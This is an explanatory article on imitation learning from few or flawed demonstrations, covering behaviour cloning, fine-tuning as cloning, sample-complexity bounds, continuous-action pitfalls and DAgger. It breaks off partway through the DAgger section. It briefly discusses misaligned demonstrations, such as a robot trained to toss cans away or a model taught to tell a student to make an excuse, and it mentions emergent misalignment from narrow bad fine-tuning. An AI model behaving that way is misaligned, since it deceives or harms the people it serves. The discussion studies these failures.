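# Imitation Learning from Few and Noisy Demonstrations

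## What imitation learning is and how demonstrations fall short

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of skilled agents. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. These agents, called experts or demonstrators, may be people, conventional programs or other trained models. Developers of robots, self-driving cars, game-playing systems and language models all use imitation learning, largely because showing a task is often easier than specifying it. For example, demonstrating a good grasp is simple, but writing a formula that rewards only good grasps is hard (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

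### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

In the Can task, a robot arm has to lift a drink can out of a large bin and put it into a smaller one. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied this task in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Their human operators steered a simulated arm over the internet with smartphones. At every step the arm is in some state s (the positions of its joints and gripper, the location of the can), and the operator chooses an action a, a small movement. A demonstration is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one carry. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state.

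The horizon H is the number of decisions in one episode. One experienced operator needed 116 steps on average to move the can, and two inexperienced operators averaged 304. An episode in which the trained policy controls the arm by itself is called a rollout. Mandlekar and colleagues stopped rollouts after 400 or 500 steps. The reward is 1 if the can reaches the target bin and 0 otherwise. The experimenters use this reward to grade the policy after training, but imitation learning does not train on it.

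The same vocabulary applies to text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous reply. A language model writes such a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

| Term | Robot arm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
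| State | Positions of joints, gripper and can | The student's question and the reply so far |
| Action | The next small movement | The next token |
| Demonstration | One operator's recorded carry | One question with its model reply |
| Horizon | About 116 steps for a skilled operator | The number of tokens in the reply |
| Rollout | The arm moves the can with no operator | The model writes a reply of its own |
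| Reward | 1 if the can reaches the target bin, otherwise 0 | A reader's judgement of the reply |

J(π) is the average reward a policy π earns over its rollouts. The regret of a learned policy is the demonstrator's J minus the policy's J. If the operator succeeds in 98 carries out of 100 and the policy in 80, the regret is 0.18. Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator can be any policy, good or bad, so zero regret means only that the learned policy is as good as the demonstrator.

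### Behaviour cloning and fine-tuning are the same objective

The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning, which turns the problem into ordinary prediction: given the state, predict what the demonstrator did. With n demonstrations of H steps each, training searches for the policy that minimises

Σᵢ Σₕ −log π(aₕ | sₕ),

where i runs over the demonstrations and h over the steps within each. The term −log π is zero when the policy gives the recorded action probability 1. It is about 0.1 at probability 0.9 and about 4.6 at probability 0.01, so the sum punishes confident disagreement heavily. Minimising it amounts to finding the policy under which the recordings as a whole are most probable. The probability of a whole recording is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and the responses do not depend on the policy, so they drop out of the search. For continuous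 movements Mandlekar and colleagues write the loss as a squared distance between predicted and recorded action, which is what the log loss becomes if the policy's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained language model on example answers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives its loss as the sum of −log p(y|x) over pairs of prompt x and response y. Because the model writes token by token, the probability of the whole response is a product, π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) and so on. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

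−log π(y|x) = Σₜ −log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. With those substitutions, the line above matches the behaviour cloning loss term for term. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* also describes fine-tuning as a special case of policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. These methods raise the probability of an action in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better than expected it turned out. Fine-tuning sets the advantage to 1 for every recorded token, so it gives a fumble the same weight as a perfect grip, which explains much of the trouble with flawed data.

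### Three families of method

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines offline imitation as a setting where the learner receives n recorded trajectories and must output a policy with no further interaction. Behaviour cloning is the standard method. Nobody has to run a half-trained robot, and the demonstrator isn't needed after the recording session.

In interactive imitation, the demonstrator stays involved during training. The current policy runs, and the demonstrator then supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reached. DAgger is the best-known algorithm of this type. In other versions, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) survey in *Physical AI*, the robot requests help in unfamiliar states, or a person takes over when the robot is performing poorly. For a language model, the demonstrator is usually a stronger model that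 grades the learner's own drafts token by token. Interactive imitation produces recordings that cover the learner's mistakes, but every round takes expert time.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward the demonstrator was pursuing, then trains a policy to maximise it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as asking "why" an expert acts instead of "how". A policy trained on the right reward can still succeed when someone moves the target bin. However, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the standard model of choice that Zeng and colleagues present, the probability of preferring one action to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every action available in a state therefore leaves the probabilities of the observed choices unchanged. Fixing the reward of one reference action removes this particular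 ambiguity, but requires an assumption from outside the data.

### ALVINN and compounding error

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau described the first version, which learned from simulated road images, in *ALVINN* (1988). Generating 1,200 images took about six hours of computing, and more complicated roads would have needed a far more complicated generator. Pomerleau's follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, replaced the simulator with a human driver. While the person drove the van, the network trained with the current camera image as input and the driver's steering direction as the target output. This was behaviour cloning, using a network with 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs.

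Pomerleau saw the flaw in the plain version of this scheme. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no views from near the edge and no examples of steering back. Once the network drives, a slightly wrong turn moves the van off centre. The next picture then differs a little from anything in training, so the next turn is likely to be worse, and the van drifts further. This is called compounding error. The same problem affects an arm that grips the can a centimetre off centre and then has to carry it tilted, which no operator ever did, and a language model that has to continue from its own clumsy opening sentence. Foster and colleagues show that how fast the error grows with the horizon depends on the loss and the kind of policy.

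To fix this, software generated the missing situations by shifting and rotating each camera picture to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to either side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new picture, it computed the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's line. After about five minutes of training while a person drove at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20, the van's top speed. The method relied on geometry, because a known camera position and a simple steering model were enough to calculate both what the camera would have shown and what the driver should have done. It is harder to apply to a task such as handling a can that is slipping out of a gripper, for which nobody has an equally simple formula.

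### Four ways demonstrations fall short

Most demonstration data is imperfect. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of imitation in scheduling, routing and similar problems, notes that human experts may be inconsistent and that optimal solutions can take too much computation to find, so most applications use imperfect examples. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) lists other defects, including suboptimal actions, mistakes, noise and motions the robot cannot perform. It helps to group these defects by how collecting more of the same data affects them.

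There can be too few demonstrations to cover the range of situations the policy will face. If the can stood near the left wall of the bin in all five recordings, the policy has no example of reaching right. Easy tasks tolerate small datasets. Mandlekar and colleagues kept a fifth of their recordings, 40 to 60 demonstrations, and still got success rates of 75% to 100% on Can and on a simpler lifting task, but performance dropped sharply on harder tasks. Gao and colleagues report 10 to 150 demonstrations for adapting OpenVLA, a pretrained robot model, to new tasks on one type of arm. Even a large dataset can cover a narrow range of situations. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that driving performance can get worse as data accumulates, because ordinary driving accumulates faster than unusual situations do.

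Random noise consists of slips that differ from one recording to the next, such as a missed grasp, a twitch of the thumb or a typing error in a model reply. Sriraman and colleagues model the noisy demonstrator as a mixture, (1 − η) · π* + η · ν, where π* is the clean expert, ν is some distribution of stray actions and η is the share of steps that come from ν. Even a small η matters in long tasks. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 31% of 116-step recordings contain no errors, compared with only about 5% of 304-step recordings. In any single state, however, the right action is still the most common one, and more data makes that clearer. A policy that always takes its most probable action can therefore leave out slips the demonstrator kept making, which makes random noise an exception to the claim in *What Broke & Why* (2026) that an imitator can at best equal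 its demonstrator.

ALVINN had this problem too. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a store of 200 training pictures in which 15 new ones replaced 15 old ones at each cycle. Ten of the discarded pictures were those the network already handled best. Choosing all 15 this way would have slowly filled the store with pictures from moments when the driver had briefly steered wrong, because the network could never fit them, so Pomerleau chose the other five at random.

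A systematic error repeats the same wrong action in the same kind of situation, so averaging does not remove it. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes an operator who teaches a robot to pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, a grip that tends to slip. The equivalent in the Can task is an operator who always pinches the can by its rim. A hundred more such demonstrations only make the policy more likely to grip the rim. In Zeng and colleagues' email example, the model reply leaves the date as a bracketed blank for the student to fill in. A model trained on many such replies is likely to leave blanks even when the student has given the date.

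Misaligned demonstrations show behaviour that nobody wants the policy to adopt, however skilfully the demonstrator performs it. Mandlekar and colleagues tested their effect by having one experienced operator record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the operator put the can in the correct bin, and in the other, the operator picked it up and tossed it out of the workspace. Behaviour cloning with a short memory of past steps reached 70% success on the mixture, compared with near-perfect success on the 100 good demonstrations alone. A perfect copy of the mixture would succeed only half the time. The 70% figure may be higher partly because the scoring used the best checkpoint from each training run. In the email example, the misaligned reply tells the student to "just say you were busy". Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example can also cause bad behaviour in unrelated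 areas, an effect called emergent misalignment.

### Failing at the task and succeeding at the wrong one

A competence failure occurs when a robot cannot do the task, such as when its arm closes the gripper on empty air. An alignment failure occurs when the robot capably does something other than what its developers intended, such as lifting the can cleanly and throwing it across the room. Too few demonstrations and random noise mostly cause competence failures, while misaligned demonstrations mostly cause alignment failures. But too few demonstrations can also cause an alignment failure. If the target bin was on the left in every recording, a policy may skillfully carry cans to the left wherever the bin is now.

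*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes a statistical version of the distinction. It splits a model's error into squared bias, the tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to be wrong in different ways. On this account, failures look like misalignment when bias dominates and like industrial accidents when variance dominates. Repeating a trial to see whether the failure recurs is a useful first test, but it isn't conclusive, because an incompetent arm can also fail consistently, for example by closing its gripper two centimetres left of the can every time.

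A policy can match its demonstrations closely and still suffer either failure. The cloning loss covers only states the demonstrator visited, whereas a rollout goes wherever the policy's own actions lead. The loss also averages over all 116 steps, though success may depend on the two or three in which the gripper closes. Mandlekar and colleagues measured the effect by choosing the saved version of a policy with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations. Its success rate was 10% to 100% lower, in relative terms, than that of the best saved version.

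A policy can also match the demonstrations closely while relying on the wrong cues. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, where the ditch was on the left. Its detectors for the road itself were weak, and it had been steering mainly by the ditch. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* describes a similar problem. In recorded driving, a stationary car, for instance at a red light, almost always stays still in the next moment. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" therefore predicts the driver's behavior very well, but a car following it would never start moving again.

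When demonstrations are misaligned, imitating them more closely makes the behaviour worse. Because regret is measured against the demonstrator, a perfect clone of the operator who threw away every second can would have zero regret. Sriraman and colleagues avoid this problem for noisy demonstrations by measuring regret against the clean expert π*, while the learner sees only the noisy one. For misaligned behaviour, the equivalent standard is what the developer wanted, which the recordings alone do not contain.

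## How many demonstrations are needed

Learning theorists answer this question with two kinds of bound. An upper bound guarantees that a method's regret after n demonstrations stays below some amount. A lower bound shows that there are tasks on which every method has at least some amount of regret. Much of the debate since 2010 has been about whether tasks with a longer horizon H (the number of steps) need more demonstrations, and how many more. The bounds below are for clean demonstrations, since random noise can make the number required grow exponentially with H, as Sriraman and colleagues show.

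### Why small mistakes can cost εH²

In a task such as keeping a car in its lane for H seconds, a policy might receive up to 1 unit of reward at each one-second step. In states the demonstrator would have visited, a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. If the car always recovered within one step, the expected loss would be εH.

Ross and Bagnell worked out the pessimistic case in 2010, and Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Suppose it never gets back on track and earns nothing in the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is then

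Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1) ≤ min{H, εH²},

with t running from 1 to H. Each probability in the sum is at most ε, each remaining stretch is at most H steps long, and there are H terms, which gives εH². The loss also can't exceed H, the most that any episode pays.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound εH² is 100, which is the total reward available. The exact expected loss without recovery is about 37, still far more than the loss of 1 when the policy recovers immediately from each mistake.

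| ε | H | Loss with instant recovery | Loss with no recovery | Bound min{H, εH²} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 114 | 200 |

At ε = 0.001, doubling the horizon H nearly quadruples the loss. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how much reward a mistake can take away. Only the first factor applies in the Can task, where the total reward for an episode is either 1 or 0. The loss is then at most the chance of making any mistake, which is 63% over 100 steps with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. The general form of the bound is R · H · ε, where R is the largest total reward possible in an episode.

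This argument takes ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how far n demonstrations can reduce the loss in a small world with |S| states, where the demonstrator may follow a different rule at each step. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator wherever it has seen what the demonstrator does, and guesses elsewhere. If the demonstrator is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state at the same step, behaviour cloning has an expected error rate of at most about |S|/n. Multiplying by H² gives a regret of at most about |S|H²/n.

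They then proved that no method can improve on this rate across all such tasks. Some states are so rare that n episodes will probably miss them, leaving the learner with no data on what the demonstrator would do there or where each action leads. The proof uses tasks in which a wrong guess in such a state ruins the rest of the episode. The result holds even if the learner can act in the environment for n episodes and ask the demonstrator what to do in each state it reaches. With 20 states and 100 steps, reducing the regret to 10 units out of 100 takes about 20,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants.

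Ross and Bagnell's original example was weaker evidence because behaviour cloning solves it perfectly from a single demonstration. The example showed only that one particular policy with error rate ε loses about εH².

Knowing how the environment responds to actions lowers the regret. A robotics team with an accurate simulator has roughly this knowledge. Rajaraman and colleagues' method, Mimic-MD, copies the demonstrator in states that appear in the recordings. In other states, it chooses actions so that how often it visits each state matches the recordings as closely as possible. Its regret is at most about |S|H^(3/2)/n, which is 1 unit instead of 10 in the example.

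### Counting whole recordings removes the horizon

Foster and colleagues reached a much more favourable result for ordinary behaviour cloning with the log loss. If the demonstrator is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of complete recordings, and R is again the largest total reward per episode. Π is the policy class, the set of policies that training could return, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails because the recordings happen to be unrepresentative. H does not appear in the guarantee. The result also requires Π to contain the demonstrator's policy.

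The simplest case shows why. Suppose every policy in Π is deterministic and training keeps only those that agree with every recorded action. Take a candidate that disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere in a share q of episodes. The chance that all n recordings miss the disagreement is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most |Π| · e^(−qn). Setting this equal to δ gives

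q = log(|Π|/δ) / n.

So, with probability 1 − δ, the surviving policy matches the demonstrator at every step in all but a fraction q of episodes. Disagreement in an episode lowers the return by at most R, so regret is at most R · q. Each recording counts once, whether it has 50 steps or 500.

The older calculation first averages mistakes over steps, which loses information about how they are spread across episodes. An average error rate of 1% over 100-step episodes could mean that one episode in 100 is wrong throughout, or that every episode contains one mistake. The older bound must cover the worse case, so it multiplies by the episode length, H. But a policy that errs once in every episode contradicts every recording, so training would have rejected it immediately.

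Neural networks output probabilities, so they rarely agree or disagree with the demonstrator outright. The argument still applies to them if they are trained with the log loss, because minimising it fits the distribution of whole recordings. Standard theory bounds the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, by 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic demonstrator, the share of episodes with a disagreement is at most four times this squared distance. That share is the same whether the demonstrator or the learner is in control, because both would have produced any episode without a disagreement. Testing the learner on the states it reaches itself therefore adds no further penalty.

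With R = 1, log|Π| = 50, n = 1000 and H = 100, the new bound is 50/1000, or 0.05, ignoring constants and δ. The older bound is 100 times larger, at 5, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 when the total reward per episode is at most 1. With the factor of 8 and δ = 0.05 included, the new bound rises to about 0.43, and it takes about 8,600 recordings to bring it down to 0.05.

Regret can still depend on the horizon H through either R or Π. If each step gives a reward of up to 1, R equals H. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, log|Π| is a sum of H terms. The table gives the regret in these cases, ignoring constants, where Π₁ denotes the choices available at a single step.

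| | One set of parameters for all steps | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode pays at most 1 | log∣Π∣ / n | H · log∣Π₁∣ / n |
| Each step pays at most 1 | H · log∣Π∣ / n | H² · log∣Π₁∣ / n |

Rajaraman and colleagues studied the setting in the bottom right cell, so their H² result is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result. Nearly all practical systems, including language models, reuse the same parameters at every step.

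Copying a demonstrator whose actions vary takes more demonstrations. If the same operator sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the worst-case regret becomes about R · √(log|Π|/n). In the worked example, that is 0.22 instead of 0.05, and halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this slower rate in general. The increase in regret is smaller when the demonstrator's choices make little difference to the reward, as when both routes around the obstacle are equally good.

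### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying H from 50 to 500 in two simulated tasks. In Walker2d, a two-legged figure with six controllable joints has to walk to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots down enemies. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers made deterministic by always taking the average or most probable action. The learner had the same architecture with fresh random weights, so a perfect copy was possible. The researchers also rescaled rewards so that the demonstrator's average did not grow with the horizon.

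For a fixed number of recordings, regret stayed about the same in Walker2d as episodes got longer, and fell slightly in BeamRider. One suggested explanation is that longer recordings contain more examples of the same skill. These tasks suit the theory, since walking for 500 steps takes no more skill than walking for 50.

In a third task, a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Regret rose with the length of the answer, and so did the size of the demonstrator network's weights, which served as a rough measure of how complicated a policy the task requires. The proposed explanation is that longer answers needed a larger Π, and the extra regret came from log|Π|. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute when nobody can measure log|Π| directly.

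### When the policy class does not contain the demonstrator

The guarantee assumes that some policy in Π matches the demonstrator exactly. This assumption fails when an operator remembers where an object was before it went out of view but the robot's policy sees only the current camera image. It also fails when a small language model learns from a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one in Π.

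Let d be the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator's trajectories and those of the closest policy in Π. The learned policy's distance from the demonstrator, measured the same way, is at most C · d plus a term that shrinks as recordings accumulate. For log-loss training, C is about H · log W / δ, where W is the largest factor by which the demonstrator's probability for an action exceeds a policy's. With d = 0.001 and H = 100, on a task with total reward at most 1, the C · d term would allow a regret of about 0.03 if C were 1 and about 0.32 if C were H. More recordings do not reduce this part of the regret, because neither C nor d depends on the number of recordings n.

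Training can select a policy that fails more often than the alternative. Suppose policy A copies the demonstrator perfectly except when the can is lying on its side, which happens in one recording out of 1,000. In that recording, it gives each of the 100 correct actions a probability of only 1/1000. Policy B gives the correct action a probability of 0.995 at every step. Policy A's loss is about 691 on the one bad recording and zero on the rest, an average of 0.69. Policy B's loss is about 0.50 on every recording, so training selects B. But B makes at least one mistake in 39% of episodes, whereas A fails in 0.1%.

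The log loss puts no limit on how much one badly predicted recording can count. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, fixes this by comparing candidates in pairs and capping each recording's influence on the comparison. It would choose A, and in general it makes C a constant that does not depend on H. However, training a large network this way is impractical because it requires searching for the best policy and its strongest rival at the same time.

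Two other repairs require less computation. The first is to train several policies on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among them, which removes the 1/δ from C. The second is to mix a little of the demonstrator's probability into the loss at each step, which limits the damage from actions to which the policy assigns almost no probability. This requires access to the demonstrator's probabilities, which a developer may have when copying one language model into another but not when recording human operators.

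With either repair, C still grows in proportion to H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that sums per-step losses has this limitation, although their proof uses tasks where d is only 2^(−H). At H = 100, even 100 times that amount is negligible. The growth for the plain log loss matters more in practice, because it also occurs when d is of ordinary size. The direct remedy, where possible, is to enlarge Π, for instance by giving the robot's policy a memory of earlier images.

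### When actions are continuous

The trajectory argument relies on the learner reproducing the demonstrator's actions exactly. A language model can do this because it picks from a finite list of tokens, but a robot that should turn a joint by 3 degrees will turn it by 3.001 or 2.998. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which the average error falls as 1/n but the chance of an exact match stays at zero, however large n is. The learner's performance then depends on whether the small errors grow.

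Suppose a robot is 1 millimetre off its path. Without correction, the deviation grows by 5% at each step, and depending on an unknown property of the machine, it either stays on the same side of the path or switches sides each time. A correction of −1.05 times the deviation returns the robot to the path in one step if the deviation stays on the same side, but makes the deviation 2.1 times as large if it switches sides. No fixed multiple of the deviation works for both machines. The best compromise is to do nothing, which leaves the robot about 13 centimetres off after 100 steps. The recordings don't show which machine it is, because the demonstrator never left the path.

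That machine is unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem is more surprising because it concerns stable systems, in which deviations die out if left alone. They constructed two such systems, each with a smooth, deterministic demonstrator whose corrections keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings cover only one direction of motion, and the two cases look identical in that direction. If a smooth policy reproduces the recorded responses, no correction it makes in the unrecorded direction is safe for both systems.

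The theorem covers every method that learns only from recordings and returns a simple policy. A simple policy changes smoothly with the state, has no memory and adds the same kind of random noise everywhere. In the worst case, the policy's error when acting alone is at least about 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's states, until the error when acting alone reaches a ceiling. The multiplier is about 130 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200.

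With n demonstrations, the error on the demonstrator's states falls as n^(−s/k), where k is the dimension of the function being learned and s measures its smoothness. If s = 2 and k = 4, offsetting a multiplier of 130 takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. For unstable systems of high enough dimension, the multiplier is 2^H, and no policy can avoid it.

One remedy is to use a less simple policy. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at a time and executes them without observing the state in between. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action, so its randomness can vary with the state. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations of their difficult stable system, plain cloning with a squared-distance loss built up large errors. Its error in rollouts rose during training even as its loss on held-out recordings fell. A diffusion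 policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. These simulations support the theory, but they are poor evidence about which method suits a real robot. The system was stable without any control, so sending random commands beat every learned policy.

Better recordings are another remedy. Simple behaviour cloning works if the demonstrator's states are spread smoothly over a region rather than along a thin path, and the demonstrator's corrections keep the system stable. Its error then grows roughly in proportion to H, even if the system would be unstable without control. This spread can be produced by adding small random disturbances during recording, which the demonstrator has to correct.

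Developers can also divide continuous actions into a finite set of bins and train with the log loss, as many transformer-based robot models do. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) gives conditions under which this is safe. The system must be stable around the demonstrator's behaviour, and nearby states must have nearly the same action probabilities. For a deterministic demonstrator and a reward of up to 1 per step, regret is then the sum of a term that falls as H · log|Π|/n and a rounding term that grows only polynomially with H.

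More recordings do not remove the regret caused by rounding, but finer bins reduce it. Ordinary smoothness, where a small change in state causes only a small change in action, is not enough to keep errors from growing exponentially. Cao and Xie also found that evenly spaced bins satisfy the conditions more reliably than bins learned from data, which can have a small average rounding error and still cause large regret.

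Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet Foster and colleagues saw no growth in regret at horizons up to 500 steps. Exponential growth is a worst case that some real control tasks avoid. But if Simchowitz and colleagues are right that exact matching is impossible when actions are continuous, the horizon-free theorem doesn't explain the Walker2d result either.

### When a question has many correct answers

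A mathematics problem may have millions of acceptable written solutions, differing in method, wording and punctuation. How a demonstrator chooses among them may be too complicated for any small policy class to describe, even if correctness is simple to define. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the assumption about the demonstrator's policy with the assumption that the true rule for grading answers is one of K candidates. They treat a complete answer as a single action, so their analysis does not involve H.

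Training by maximum likelihood, or equivalently minimising the log loss, can fail in this setting. In Joshi and colleagues' first example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate grading rules, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both. The first rule is the true one, so every demonstrated answer is 0. Both rules are consistent with this data, and a policy that answers 0 on the training questions and 1 on all others has the highest possible likelihood. If nearly all test questions are new, this policy is nearly always wrong.

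Maximum likelihood can still fail if we consider only policies that choose evenly among all the answers a rule accepts. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers, a false rule accepts 100, and the two share only one answer. If the demonstrator always gives the shared answer, the policy for the false rule assigns it a probability of 1/100, and the policy for the true rule assigns it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule, and the resulting policy is right 1% of the time, however many demonstrations are given.

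Joshi and colleagues' learner works with the grading rules directly. It starts with a weight of 1 on each and goes through the training questions in order:

1. It gives the answer with the largest total weight of rules accepting it.
2. It looks at the demonstrator's answer and sets the weight of every rule that rejects that answer to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

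The learner makes at most log₂ K mistakes, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were correct. It chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so doubling never adds more weight than is removed, and the total never rises above K. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M, which can't exceed K. With 1,024 candidate rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, while a plain majority vote among the surviving rules can make a number of mistakes proportional to K.

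In the example with answers 0 and 1, the learner answers 0 to new questions because both rules accept it. To produce a policy for later use, Joshi and colleagues run the learner once through n demonstrations, then answer each new question with a randomly chosen version of the learner from that run. If every demonstration is correct, the regret is about (log K) / n. If the demonstrator sometimes gives inferior answers, the regret falls more slowly as n grows, with the rate moving towards √(log K / n).

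This learner is impractical as a replacement for supervised fine-tuning because it keeps a separate weight for every grading rule and has to find the best answer among all possible texts. In Joshi and colleagues' example, the set of rules is every possible setting of a transformer with N parameters of 32 bits each, or 2^(32N) rules. The result does establish that correct demonstrations can contain enough information to answer well even when likelihood training fails to use it. The failures are also worst cases. If a reasonably small policy class contains the demonstrator, maximum likelihood achieves a rate of log|Π|/n.

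### Using the bounds in practice

None of these formulas gives a usable number of demonstrations for a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has a log|Π| of up to about 22 million, so the simplest version of the bound calls for more than 400 million demonstrations to reach a regret of 0.05. But Mandlekar and colleagues got near-perfect success on the Can task with 100. Training evidently doesn't search evenly through every possible setting of the weights, and pretraining narrows the search further, but nobody can reliably estimate the effective value of log|Π| to use in the formula.

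The rates are more useful than the absolute numbers. A team can train on a quarter, a half and all of its recordings and compare the regret in rollouts. If regret halves each time the data doubles, the data resembles the favourable deterministic case. If each doubling cuts regret by only about 30%, the slower rate for a varying demonstrator is a better guide, and halving the regret will take four times the data. If regret levels off above zero, the policy class may be unable to represent the demonstrator, and a larger model or a longer memory will probably help more than more demonstrations.

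A longer task does not in itself require more demonstrations, provided that the policy uses the same parameters throughout and the skill stays the same. If regret still rises sharply with episode length, the likely causes are a missing input, a task that gets harder as it gets longer, or small control errors that compound. For continuous control, it is then better to try chunked actions and demonstrations that include corrections before collecting additional flawless demonstrations of the same path.

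A low loss on held-out recordings does not guarantee that a policy will perform well. Gao and colleagues advise checking the coverage of the data, the length of the history and action chunks, the training choices and any difference between training and deployment before blaming supervised learning. Foster and colleagues found that the choice of loss function affects how well the held-out score predicts performance. In Walker2d, held-out log loss tracked reward closely during training, while policies with nearly the same held-out squared error earned quite different rewards.

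In all of these bounds, n also counts independent recordings drawn from the same range of situations the policy will face. A thousand carries from one starting position do not meet that condition if the robot will find the can anywhere in the bin, so adding more varied demonstrations can help more than repeating similar ones.

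## Recording demonstrations or correcting the learner's own attempts

If a robot trained on 40 recordings still fails too often, its developers can use the demonstrator's next hour in two ways. The demonstrator can perform the task again, which adds situations that a competent person gets into. Or the robot can attempt the task while the demonstrator supplies the right action at each step, which adds situations that the current policy gets into, including many that a competent person avoids.

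*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares recording demonstrations with correcting the learner's own attempts in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track from which the kart can fall at any point. A linear controller learned from a person's steering to turn each screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, into a joystick position. Recording more laps of the person's driving did not reduce the number of falls, because most of the laps were alike. When the person instead corrected the controller's own driving, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

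### DAgger step by step

The method with corrections was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task by itself.
3. For every state the policy reached, the demonstrator gives the action they would have taken there.
4. These new pairs of state and action join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
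5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the developers keep whichever policy did best in validation.

An experiment with Super Mario Bros. shows what corrections add. The demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often ended up right against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and stayed stuck. Under DAgger, the planner labelled those moments too, and later policies learned to get free. They covered about 2,980 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The distance rose slightly to 3,030 when the planner took a share of the actions during data collection and that share was halved each round, probably because the early data contained fewer copies of the same stuck position.

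The guarantee for DAgger replaces the H² of the older cloning bound with a single H, under a condition. Let ε be how often the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in states the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a series of episodes in which the policy controls the first t steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. Raising t by one changes a single action, which costs at most u when the two disagree. Going from t = 0 to t = H adds up H such changes, so

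regret ≤ u · H · ε.

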